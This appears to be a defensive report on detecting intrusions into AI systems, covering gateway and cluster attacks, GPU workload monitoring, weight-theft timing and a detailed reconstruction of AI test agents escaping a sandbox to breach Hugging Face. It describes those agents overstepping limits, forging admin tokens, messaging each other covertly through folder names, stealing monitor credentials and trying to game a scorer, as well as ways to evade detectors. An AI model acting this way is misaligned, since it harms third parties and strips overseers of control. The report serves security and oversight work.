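The same attack shows that an intrusion may be hard to detect from one account's log. The LiteLLM team had published a master key by mistake in May, noticed, and failed to revoke it. On 10 October an attacker used it to get a token belonging to the owner of the project's code, and then got tokens for two more engineers. Eleven days later the attacker used one engineer's account to trigger the poisoned release, another's to approve it, and the third's to delete the records of the release process. Each engineer had permission to do what their account did, so a detector would have had to compare the accounts, for example by checking whether they acted from the same address within minutes of each other.

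Help Net Security reports that LiteLLM also found an unexpected user account with a harmless-looking name on one of its internal systems. Deleting the release records left investigators with fewer logs. To prevent this kind of loss, defenders copy logs to a separate system that the accounts they monitor cannot change, and they can then treat a deletion as a reason to raise an alarm.

### Changes to the cluster

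Many AI clusters run on Kubernetes, software that decides which machine runs which container. A container is a packaged program with its own files and a restricted view of the machine it runs on. A privileged container has few of those restrictions, so whoever controls it can often take over the machine. Kubernetes can log every request to create a container or change how one runs.

The best-documented intrusion of this kind took place at a cryptocurrency company in 2025. Google's investigators linked the intrusion to North Korea with moderate confidence. The Hacker News' *UNC4899 Breached Crypto Firm After Developer AirDropped Trojanized File to Work Device* (2026) describes the steps. The intruders altered the cluster's deployment settings so that every new pod downloaded a backdoor. They made the company's software-release system print its access tokens into the logs, and took one with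 extensive permissions. They used that token to enter a privileged pod, break out of its container and install another backdoor. They then found database passwords in a different pod's settings and used them to reset customers' accounts.

Kubernetes could have logged the altered deployment settings, but only a sensor on the host machine could have recorded the escape from the container. A sensible rule is to raise an alarm when any account except the release system creates a privileged container. The rule needs this exemption because GPU drivers and storage software often run in privileged containers, and a routine upgrade may start hundreds of them. The rule is weaker in this case because the intruders held the release system's stolen token.

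Malware can also spread through a cluster without a person directing it. An earlier poisoned version of LiteLLM, from March 2026, stole Kubernetes settings, spread across clusters and installed permanent backdoors. People noticed it because it crashed inside a code editor, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware*. Better-written malware might have gone unnoticed for longer.

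### Network connections

Training machines mostly exchange data with each other and with storage, so a connection to an unfamiliar outside address deserves attention. In the attacks that Microsoft investigated, the compromised machines contacted a cryptocurrency mining pool, callback services, and servers identified only by IP address. Attackers, like security testers, use callback services to check whether they can make a target contact an outside address.

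The volume of outgoing traffic is a weaker sign of theft when the secret is small, such as a list of keys, or when the data leaves in pieces. One attacker sent out stolen database records in small encoded pieces. The traffic's destination doesn't reveal the theft either when an intruder hides stolen data in an inference server's ordinary replies.

Microsoft recommends blocking all outgoing connections from a gateway except those to approved services. This helps detect intrusions as well as prevent them. If a gateway needs to connect to only three model providers, even one blocked attempt to reach another address is worth examining. This approach would not work for research machines, because their users download new code and data from all over the internet.

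### Why "normal" is hard to learn on a research cluster

An inference server may run the same program for weeks, but people on a research cluster launch new code all day, install packages that nobody there has used before, and start large jobs at night. A detector that flags new activity will raise alarms about most of the staff there.

Irregular work also widens the range that a statistical detector accepts. Denning's test flags a value more than *d* standard deviations from the mean. Suppose a researcher reads 0.01 terabytes on nine days and 5 terabytes on the tenth, when a training run starts. The mean is about 0.5 terabytes and the standard deviation about 1.5. With *d* = 4, the test raises no alarm below 6.5 terabytes a day. A thief with this researcher's password could copy six terabytes in a day without triggering it, three times the size of a trillion-parameter model stored at two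 bytes per number.

The profile may not describe just one person. If many researchers' jobs run under a shared service account, the detector learns their combined habits, and an intruder only has to resemble one researcher. AI coding agents add to the problem because they start shells and edit files all day on someone else's behalf. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes malware that takes advantage of this by putting its files in the hidden folders of AI coding tools, where they look like ordinary developer files.

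Defenders can rely less on learned patterns of normal activity and more on explicit rules. They can compare what each machine is running with the jobs submitted to the scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines. They can also watch for actions that few experiments require, such as changing the cluster's permissions, reading another team's keys or switching off logging. For coding agents, Elastic similarly recommends raising alarms about outcomes, such as access to credentials or connections to unusual destinations, and not exempting everything that a trusted tool starts. Anomaly detection is more useful on the production machines, provided that researchers do not experiment there.

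### Microsoft's three break-ins

AI gateways are a good place for such detection because they do much the same thing all day. In August 2026 Microsoft described break-ins at three kinds of AI system: a LiteLLM gateway; RAGFlow, which lets a model answer questions from an organisation's documents; and Kestra, which runs automated workflows. Microsoft is highly confident that the attackers probably got in through each system's exposure to the internet.

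At the LiteLLM gateway, the attackers probably combined two flaws. One let a logged-in user run commands through a test function, and the other let an outsider skip the login. The table shows the main steps, with the alerts that Microsoft lists for Defender, its security product.

| What the attackers did | Trace | Alert listed by Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Ran commands through the gateway | The gateway started shells and Python | Shell started by an AI program |
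| Searched the gateway's settings for keys and passwords, and sent them out | A read of the settings file, then outgoing connections | Collection of data from the machine |
| Downloaded a program and disguised it as a system service | A new program running from a temporary folder | Program started from a folder that anyone can write to |
| Checked for administrator rights, open ports and rival miners | A burst of system commands | No separate entry |
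| Prepared the processor for mining cryptocurrency | A kernel module loaded with unusual permissions | Suspicious kernel module; possible mining |
| Copied model settings and customers' keys from the database | Python loading database software and connecting | Collection of data from the machine |
| Arranged to get back in | A new login key, scheduled tasks and files locked against deletion | New login key; new scheduled task |

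Mining was probably the easiest step to detect, but by then the attackers had already taken the keys. Removing only the miner would have left them with access to every model behind the gateway. According to Microsoft, the earliest high-value sign in this case was the gateway starting a shell.

The RAGFlow attack left fewer obvious traces. First the attacker got the server to fetch a web address, which produced a connection to a callback service but no new process. Several days later the attacker ran code on the server and added a hidden file that loaded each time RAGFlow started. Whenever someone entered a key for a model provider, the hidden code copied the key and sent it away. It suppressed its own errors so that RAGFlow kept working. The attacker used no miner or interactive shell, and the hidden code ran inside the legitimate program, so the remaining signs were the altered files and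 connections to an unfamiliar address. The earlier connection to the callback service could have warned defenders days in advance, though companies that hire security testers will see similar connections.

Kestra normally runs scripts, so a shell started by Kestra is weak evidence of a break-in. Attackers got past its login and submitted a malicious workflow that used the control channel of Docker, the software running the containers, to read the settings of every other container on the machine. Reading those settings is a better sign of a break-in, because few workflows need to do it. The attackers also installed a renamed miner. Later they ran a collection script without first saving it as a file and stored the results in Kestra's own database, where a monitor looking for new files or large outgoing transfers would be unlikely to find them.

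Microsoft lists the behaviours its product is meant to recognise, but doesn't say when the first alert came in each case or how often the same alerts go off on healthy systems. Microsoft also sells the product. It could reconstruct these attacks because the machines were already sending it telemetry, so its account would not include break-ins on AI systems without a sensor.

Even with good telemetry, traces from different layers can be hard to connect. On 12 June 2026 the security company Darktrace saw a LiteLLM gateway in Amazon's cloud mining cryptocurrency, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The gateway had permission to use Amazon's hosted AI models. SecurityBuzz's *Cryptomining on AI Gateway Shows Cloud Risks Moving Into AI Stack* reports that suspicious account activity followed a day later, but that Darktrace could not confirm a connection. A rule that required both signals would have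 treated them as one attack, perhaps wrongly.

### AI models running inside victims' clouds

Some intruders break into computers to run their own AI models on them. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in September, describes attackers who installed open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in cloud systems they had broken into. It is less certain who the attackers were, but Google suspects a group it calls UNC6508, which it links to China and to a long campaign against medical, academic and military research institutions.

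Anthropic noticed and banned the 832 accounts in its study, but no model provider can do this to an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a victim's machines, because the attacker sends it no prompts.

The targets of further attacks also lose a warning sign, which is traffic from a suspicious address. In a different campaign in the report, an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud and built a group of AI agents there, which harvested thousands of credentials in under six hours. SiliconANGLE reports that the traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own addresses. A service that blocks addresses with a bad reputation would probably have let it through. Checking whether a stolen key is being used from a new place may also fail if the key belongs to the organisation whose machines the attacker is using.

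Victims mostly have to detect a break-in themselves. An intruder who installs a model may download tens or hundreds of gigabytes of weights, start new containers and keep GPUs busy for hours. In an April 2026 case, an intruder with a leaked access token started containers running agent software and asked the cloud provider to raise the limit on high-performance hardware, according to Channel Insider's *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk*. Such requests are rare enough for a person to check each one. The cloud bill is a later sign, and a monthly bill arrives too late to stop a campaign that takes six hours. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that thefts of AI computing and model access have cost victims hundreds of thousands in fraudulent cloud charges.

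### Identifying what a GPU is doing

The easiest check on a GPU is to compare its activity with the scheduler's records. If a chip is busy and nobody has submitted a job for it, somebody should find out why. This check wouldn't have exposed the miners in Microsoft's cases, because they used the machines' ordinary processors. It is also less useful when an intruder adds work to a chip that is already busy.

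Most monitoring relies on the chip's built-in counters, which report power, temperature and other measurements through the machine's own software. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that someone with full control of the machine can reset, forge or suppress these counters. They wanted to help outside inspectors check on GPU owners, but an intruder with administrator rights can tamper with the counters just as an owner can.

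Their alternative is to give the GPU a task and time the answer. An outside computer sends a puzzle containing a fresh random number, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance, and checks that the answer is correct. After many rounds, it calculates the average response time *T*. The GPU passes if *T* ≤ 1/λ, where λ is the lowest acceptable number of rounds per second. A hidden job competing for the GPU slows the answers and raises *T*.

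Different puzzles strain different parts of the chip. Large matrix multiplications occupy the circuits that perform most AI computation, while a puzzle whose steps must run in sequence tests whether the chip can work without interruption. Another puzzle needs a lot of memory, and the answer takes longer if its data have to sit outside the GPU's own memory, perhaps because a hidden model already fills it. Monfared and colleagues present the timings as rough indicators, not proof. The puzzles also take up computing time and power that the company would rather use for its own work.

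Power measurements can also show what kind of work a chip is doing. Training repeats three steps. The model processes examples (the forward pass), the software calculates how each weight should change (the backward pass), and then it changes the weights (the optimiser update). Inference has only the forward pass. During the update, the chip spends much of its time moving data in and out of memory, so its power draw falls briefly, which makes training recognisable from outside.

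Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 GPU and recorded the current in five-second stretches, at about 10 million readings a second. They ran 17 open-weight models, each doing inference and three kinds of training, and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. They recorded each of these 93 workloads ten times, for a total of 930 recordings. They then trained a random forest, a classifier in which many simple decision trees vote, on 30 features of the signal. It first classified each recording as AI or non-AI, then classified the AI recordings as training or inference.

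The classifier was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data. Always guessing "training", the most common class, would have been right 55% of the time. Accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, so a cheaper probe might be enough.

They also made another 680 recordings to test whether an operator could disguise training as inference. They tried four disguises, all of which changed the rhythm of the training or mixed inference into it. The hardest to detect hid small updates to a few weights among long stretches of inference. A classifier trained only on undisguised work caught this one 30–74% of the time, depending on the model, but caught one of the others every time. They then trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught 48–88% of the training hidden by the hardest disguise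 and at least 99% for each of the other three.

Adding a check for the brief dip in power during an update raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98%. But Gargiulo and Kulp designed this check with that disguise in mind, so the figure doesn't show how well the check would work against a new one. They set its threshold so that it added no false alarms on the recordings used to set it, but it did add some on other recordings. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%, which is expensive for someone who paid for the chips but might not deter a thief.

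An older method than the probe reads the chip's own counters once a second. Gargiulo and Kulp cite a 2026 study of this method by Rahman and Tajdari. With recordings of 15 to 60 seconds, it averaged 98.2% accuracy across twenty kinds of disguise but reached only 42.6% on its hardest case. The two studies used different disguises and recordings, so their results are not directly comparable. The probe's clearer advantage is that an intruder cannot forge its readings with software on the machine.

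An accuracy of 97% still leaves many errors for intrusion detection. A day contains 17,280 five-second stretches, so the classifier would mislabel about 500 per GPU per day. Combining many stretches would help if the errors were scattered, but not if the classifier always misread the same model. The tests covered only one chip and models with up to 21 billion parameters. In the inference recordings, the models read text in bulk without writing any answers, so a real chat service could look different. The 25 other workloads did not include cryptocurrency mining, which earlier researchers had detected on GPUs from magnetic leakage.

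Even a correct label may not show whether a machine is being misused. Training on a machine reserved for inference would be a strong sign of misuse, but an intruder who ran an open-weight model there would be using it for inference too. A company that rents its GPUs also cannot attach a probe to them, so only the cloud provider could use this method against the intruders Google described.

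## How was the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face and OpenAI noticed, and what was missed?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into production systems at Hugging Face. No person directed the attack. OpenAI staff had seen related behaviour as early as May, and detection software at both companies raised alarms, so a lack of evidence was seldom the main problem.

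The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum capability, so it ran them without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet connection. The agents installed software through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran inside its research network and that could fetch files from outside. Two models took part in the break-in. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which played a much larger role, was an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

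Most of the public evidence about the alarms inside OpenAI comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The security company CrowdStrike helped check the report's key findings. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' messages and reasoning for the research organisation METR, but OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope.

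When a warning sign gets no response, the right remedy depends on the reason. Sensors may not have recorded the activity, or the logs may have contained it but no rule or person picked it out. Someone may also have noticed the sign but misread it, or understood it and not acted.

### Notes on a package server

On 8 May an agent in a training run got a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive, which it could not reach. It tried to make the Artifactory server fetch them through server-side request forgery, an attack that gets a server to make a connection the attacker cannot make directly. The attempt failed, but the agent left a file on the server. Four days later another agent, which lacked a protein database file, left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the server as a message board.

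The agents needed no software flaw to do this, because OpenAI had given them a shared Artifactory login that allowed them to write files. A detector that looked for stolen passwords or known attacks would have found nothing wrong. But the uploads were unusual, since OpenAI had provided the server so that agents could install packages. If no agent had a legitimate reason to upload anything, a rule that flagged every upload would have exposed the board on its first day. It might even have triggered on 20 April, the date of the earliest known file that an agent wrote to the server.

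On 26 May agents first succeeded in using Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI describes no response to this, and the route was still open on 4 June, when agents again used Artifactory to contact an outside address. Almost six weeks after the team saw the board in use, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not know about it.

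So this signal was seen but not acted on, or at least not effectively. OpenAI does not explain why, but it writes that agents' behaviour may not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A research team might see an agent that leaves notes for other agents as a curiosity of training, while a security team would probably ask how the agent got onto the internet.

### The alert of 27 June

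A month later the agents took over the server. At 20:15 on 26 June (all times are UTC), agents in an ExploitGym test sent Artifactory a forged administrator token with an invalid signature, and a flaw in the software caused Artifactory to return a valid token. Within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts, named "karchive7dee-admin" and "minizfe78". That evening they also downloaded a type of plugin that can run commands on the server.

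New administrator accounts are rare and easy to log, and these names matched no obvious employee or service. OpenAI reports no alarm about the accounts. The next day, its monitoring tool raised an alarm about a port sweep, in which a program tries to connect to many machines to find out which ones answer. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym test. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a network pivot, a machine through which they could get to others they could not reach directly. The on-call staff then advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

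The detector worked, and the investigation found the right explanation within the same incident, but the decision that followed was wrong. OpenAI does not explain that decision. A plausible reason is that analysts spend much of their time looking for innocent causes of alarms, and security tests are among the most common. A port sweep by an agent that was supposed to practise hacking may therefore have seemed fully explained. But the test was supposed to stay inside the sandbox, and the responders had just found agents using a shared server to reach beyond it, so tracing the alarm to the test did not make the activity harmless.

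Stopping the test that day might have limited the damage. The first confirmed use of a plugin to run commands on the server came at 04:55 on 29 June. The agents then kept control of Artifactory until 4 July and used the board to share commands, results and credentials.

The responders' finding also seems not to have reached the leaders handling the next incident, on 5 and 6 July. The responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI writes that its existence "was not apparent" in substance to those leaders.

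### An outage, a repair and a restart

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable, and an alert followed on 5 July. While restoring the server, responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised package stores, plugins that could run commands, and changed settings. They opened a security incident at 19:50. By then, agents had held administrator rights for more than eight days. Agents that put less load on the server might have kept their access for longer.

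OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. It removed the shared login from new research jobs, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests that agents could make. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, which develops Artifactory. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

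OpenAI had acted on this signal but misread the problem as a flaw in a server. Fixing the flaw did not change the agents' reasons for attacking the server. Many ExploitGym tasks may be impossible, and OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that could not solve its task and rarely gave up was likely to keep looking for another way to pass.

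Another warning came before the restart, at 12:56 on 6 July, when the rebuilt server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. OpenAI lists the attempts in its timeline but does not mention that anyone noticed them at the time.

At 00:06 on 8 July, about a day after the tests resumed, agents reached a public bug-tracking website. By 16:01 they had a new message board. They now wrote their messages as the names of folders, which they could create with the basic permissions for installing packages. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the main board in the following days, an average of over 500 an hour. A simple count of new folders per hour would probably have revealed the board, even if nobody understood the messages.

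OpenAI reports no alarm between 5 July and 19 July, though agents took control of Artifactory again during that time and left traces that no one noticed. At 08:46 on 13 July they exploited a different flaw, stole the key the server used to sign its tokens, and forged an administrator token. Half an hour later they used it to query eight functions reserved for administrators.

### The weekend at Hugging Face

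On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset, checked that they allowed changes to the platform, and shared them on the board. The attack on Hugging Face's own machines began the next morning, a Saturday. An agent uploaded a dataset file that pointed to a file on the machine that would process it. Hugging Face's software opened the dataset and returned that machine's settings, including production credentials.

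This step ran no command on the worker, so a rule about unexpected shells would have missed it. Such a rule could have caught the intrusion eleven and a half hours later, when an agent used a second flaw to make a worker run a command. Events moved quickly after that. The times in the table come from OpenAI, except those for 19:53 and 22:43, which come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own reconstruction.

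| Time (UTC) | What the agents achieved | Time since the first command |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | A worker returned its own settings and credentials | 11½ hours before |
| 11 July, 16:07 | First command on a worker | 0 |
| 11 July, 17:58 | Commands on several workers, and cloud credentials from them | Under 2 hours |
| 11 July, 19:53 | A privileged container with control of the machine beneath it | Under 4 hours |
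| 11 July, 20:18 | A key to the company's private network | Just over 4 hours |
| 11 July, 22:43 | A credential with administrator rights over several clusters | About 6½ hours |
| 12 July, 22:59 | An outside machine joined to the private network | About 31 hours |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Copies of private source code | About 33 hours |

Agents ran code on 41 production workers. OpenAI writes that they went from one worker to administrator-level and host-level access across multiple clusters in under 13 hours. The time in the table is shorter because of the credential at 22:43. It belonged to a shared connector that Hugging Face had mistakenly put in a group with full administrator rights, so one theft opened several clusters at once. Agents then needed a few more hours to explore these clusters and gain control of machines in them. By either measure, an alarm left until Monday morning would have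 come too late to contain the attack to one worker.

The agents were hard to recognise by the destination of their traffic. A small script on each compromised worker fetched a file of the agents' commands from a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds, ran any new ones, and uploaded the results to the same dataset. Workers that process Hugging Face datasets contact the platform all day, so this traffic didn't stand out. According to noze, the agents also used public text-sharing sites and similar services, all with good reputations. The timing was more distinctive, because requests every five seconds are much more regular than jobs that start when a user uploads something.

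The agents split, compressed and encrypted their messages, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest after they reproduced the agents' encryption key. A detector that searched network traffic for passwords during the attack would probably have missed most of the secrets too.

Several of Hugging Face's security systems raised signals, according to noze, including the software that watches running programs and the SIEM, which collects logs and alarms from across the company. But the severity assigned to these signals stayed too low, and nobody connected them in time to see an attack in progress. Rob T. Lee, writing for the training organisation SANS, gives a similar explanation for the earlier stage. The agents' reconnaissance appeared as separate, doubtful probes, each below the level at which Hugging Face would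 have escalated it. Lee helped write a Cloud Security Alliance post-mortem that Hugging Face's team reviewed.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, gives a more favourable account, crediting the detection to the correlation of signals in a system that uses language models to sort alarms. Both accounts can be true if the correlation worked but came late. Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and the last action it recovered dates from 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after its security team had cut off network access. That was almost 58 hours after the first worker's credentials were taken. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes the company's figure of roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure.

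Hugging Face had the signals but misread them as minor. This mistake is harder to avoid than OpenAI's on 27 June, because a platform that opens files from strangers must receive ambiguous probes constantly, and its analysts cannot escalate them all. A new shell on a worker, an unusual use of that worker's credentials and a new machine on the private network are each ambiguous too. But all three within a few hours, starting from the same worker, would be hard to explain as innocent activity.

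After the intrusion was contained, it was still unclear what had happened. SANS reports that responders could not distinguish benchmark code the agents had left behind from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

### What the 17,600 actions include

The figure most often cited for the incident, about 17,600 actions, comes from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length. The actions form about 6,280 groups and span four and a half days, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. That is about two days longer than the agents spent inside Hugging Face.

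On 9 July, agents took over an outside sandbox, a publicly accessible application that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal was using to test code, and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. While working to stop the intrusion, Hugging Face's team retrieved some of the agents' logs from this base and matched the entries against its own records.

According to noze's daily figures, 4,914 of the actions, or 28%, took place on 9 and 10 July, before any Hugging Face worker had returned its credentials. Some of the later actions also took place on the outside sandbox, so the total includes events that Hugging Face could not have detected on its own machines. Hugging Face had no signal for much of the preparation because it had no sensor on a machine that belonged to someone else.

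The recovered logs don't cover everything the agents did. Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 agents took part in the attack, and the logs come from one of their bases. The two companies' timelines also differ in places. OpenAI puts the first confirmed administrator access on the outside sandbox at 11:34 on 9 July, while noze reports commands running there with administrator rights at 04:01.

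Command logs are also weak evidence of motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

### Two investigations meet

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. It described a large group of autonomous agents that seemed to run on software built for security research. OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents when it contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intruders had reached its data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI gave in August.

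This changed at 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, when OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alarm about unusual identity-related calls by roles, or sets of permissions, that belonged to Artifactory.

The alarm concerned a different unreleased model that was taking a separate test. Its agents had found signing-key material and token-forging code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and had used them to regain administrator rights. These tools were among the traces that OpenAI had missed in mid-July. OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack because it was investigating this later one.

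The agents did most of their damage after the alarm.

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event | Time since the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alarm | 0 |
| 14:43 | Agents steal access tokens and use cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | Agents break out of a container and control the machine beneath it | 3 h 56 min |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account on Artifactory | 4 h 45 min |
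| 17:34 | Agents solve the task they were given | 5 h 31 min |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the tests | 5 h 34 min |

OpenAI acted on this signal, but too slowly for an intruder this fast. The 956 secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. OpenAI reports no sign that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the alarms, but an intruder with such credentials may be able to. In the early hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 package stores that agents had used for messages.

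The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at weekends, as did most of the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI does not say whether the timing affected its response.

The connection between the two incidents emerged later on 20 July. The agents had used a password leaked online to store stolen data in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI's responders preserved the account's contents, found Hugging Face credentials there, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of the credentials because its own intruder had stolen them.

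A long random credential is unlikely to turn up in two investigations by chance, but a match does not prove that there is only one thief. Two thieves can copy the same leaked credential, and these agents had collected many that were public. Hugging Face then supplied two more matches. Its investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. Together, the three matches made a coincidence very unlikely. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

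The companies were in contact by 17 July. If Hugging Face's investigators had found the server's name by then, an exchange of technical details could have solved the case three days earlier. OpenAI does not say when the investigators found the name. Such an exchange would also have required OpenAI to treat itself as a possible source of the attack, or Hugging Face to share evidence from an ongoing investigation with a customer.

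### How much of this is hindsight?

OpenAI writes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened. An investigator who works backwards from a break-in will find warnings that looked like noise at the time, and is less likely to list similar anomalies that were not followed by a break-in.

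OpenAI found that models in training often took unintended shortcuts, most of which involved nothing worse than finding answers on public websites or in a program's version history. It does not report how many alerts like that of 27 June its staff closed correctly. Without that number, nobody can calculate the precision of such alerts, and an outsider could easily overestimate it.

A fairer test is whether a sensible rule written before the event would have required a different decision, given the facts staff already had.

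| Signal | How it failed | What staff knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Sighting of the board, about 26 May | Seen, no effective action | An agent used the board, and there was forbidden internet access |
| Port-sweep alert, 27 June | Seen, test allowed to continue | Agents in a hacking test were using a shared server as a network pivot |
| Outage alert, 5 July | Acted on, wider problem misread | Someone had gained administrator rights over the server |
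| Rejected requests, 6 July | Unseen | Nothing on record |
| New board and second takeover, 8–13 July | Unseen | Nothing on record |
| Alarms at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Misread as minor, then acted on | Several weak signals from different systems |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | Misread by OpenAI | Autonomous agents had attacked another company |
| Identity-call alert, 19 July | Acted on slowly | Artifactory's roles were behaving oddly |

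The decision of 27 June does worst by this standard. OpenAI had turned off the models' safety filters, so the sandbox's isolation was the main protection for everyone else. Its responders then confirmed that agents were getting round that isolation. OpenAI could have followed a rule that such a test must stop when an agent crosses the boundary without foreseeing what would happen at Hugging Face, and stopping would have delayed its work. The forbidden internet access in May deserved escalation for the same reason, though the notes alone would have looked trivial to most people.

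Restarting the tests on 7 July is easier to defend. OpenAI had rebuilt the server, replaced the credentials and closed the flaw it had found. The agents found another way out within about a day, but that seems predictable mainly in hindsight. Still, they had just discovered a previously unknown flaw, which was a reason to expect more, and the leaders in charge could have made a better-informed decision if they had known about the message board. Criticism of OpenAI for not recognising its own agents in Hugging Face's disclosure relies most on hindsight, since many organisations run agents and few would have assumed that theirs were responsible.

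An earlier response might also have achieved less than it seems. According to Willison, OpenAI began training the highly persistent model on 11 June, while agents could still use the message board. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to this model and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply. Stopping one test on 27 June would not have undone that training, and new copies of the model could have made the same attempts in July. Closing the board in May, before the training began, would have removed at least one place where the model could learn to communicate without authorisation.

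### Changes to alerting

OpenAI announced a long list of changes, some of them still in development:

- a common minimum of monitoring for accounts, networks and cluster controls in all research environments
- more sensors on host machines, to detect programs that gain extra permissions
- several independent detectors for attempts to get round network restrictions, including checks for unusual volumes of traffic
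- tripwires based on deception, and automatic tests of whether the alarms work
- monitors that read the reasoning and actions of agents during training and testing, with the goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes
- round-the-clock paging for the most severe of these alerts, with an expectation that staff pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false
- tools to stop all tests of a given type at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page
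- written triggers for escalation, which cover attempts to cross a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, and clear rules on who may stop a test

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

If OpenAI had applied the 30-minute rule to the alert from its cybersecurity tool on 19 July, staff would have paused the test by about 12:35, two hours before agents read the stored secrets. As announced, though, the rule applies to alerts from the reasoning monitors. It also might not have changed the decision of 27 June, because the staff involved were not in doubt about whether the alarm was real. The written triggers address that mistake more directly, since agents had crossed a boundary and coordinated without permission.

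Hugging Face announced that it had improved its detection and alerting so that a high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which closes the gap that a weekend attack can exploit. But the system pages someone only after rating a signal as high-severity, and on 11 July it did not give the individual signals that rating. Faster paging will help against a similar attack only if Hugging Face has also improved how it combines weak signals.

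## Can the theft of model weights be seen while it is happening?

Defenders may notice the theft of model weights while it is happening because the weights are larger than most other secrets of similar value. A model with a trillion weights fills about two terabytes, which takes far longer to send out of a network than a stolen password that fits in a single message.

Weights also change little after deployment. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that a deployed model, unlike one in training, stays unaltered in GPU memory through millions of requests. A thief can therefore take the weights in pieces over several weeks and still fit them together.

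A thief who has the weights can run the model outside the provider's monitoring and safeguards. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) expect weight theft to become a less central concern as models gain more of their ability from long computation while they answer. A thief would then need a lot of computing power as well as the weights, which would probably deter a small criminal group more than a state.

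### How long a copy takes

The time is the size of the copy in bits divided by the rate at which it leaves. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits.

| Rate of outgoing data | One terabyte | The same model, compressed 16-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 83 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 14 hours |
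| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 6 days |

Defenders can stop a theft of model weights in progress only if the copying takes longer than they need to notice and stop it. The network detectors that Zhao and Hassan tested had a median delay of 40 minutes, and OpenAI took about five and a half hours after the alarm of 19 July to begin stopping its tests. A company with both delays would need just over six hours. In that time, a thief could copy a terabyte at about 360 megabits a second, or at only 22 if the copy were compressed 16-fold.

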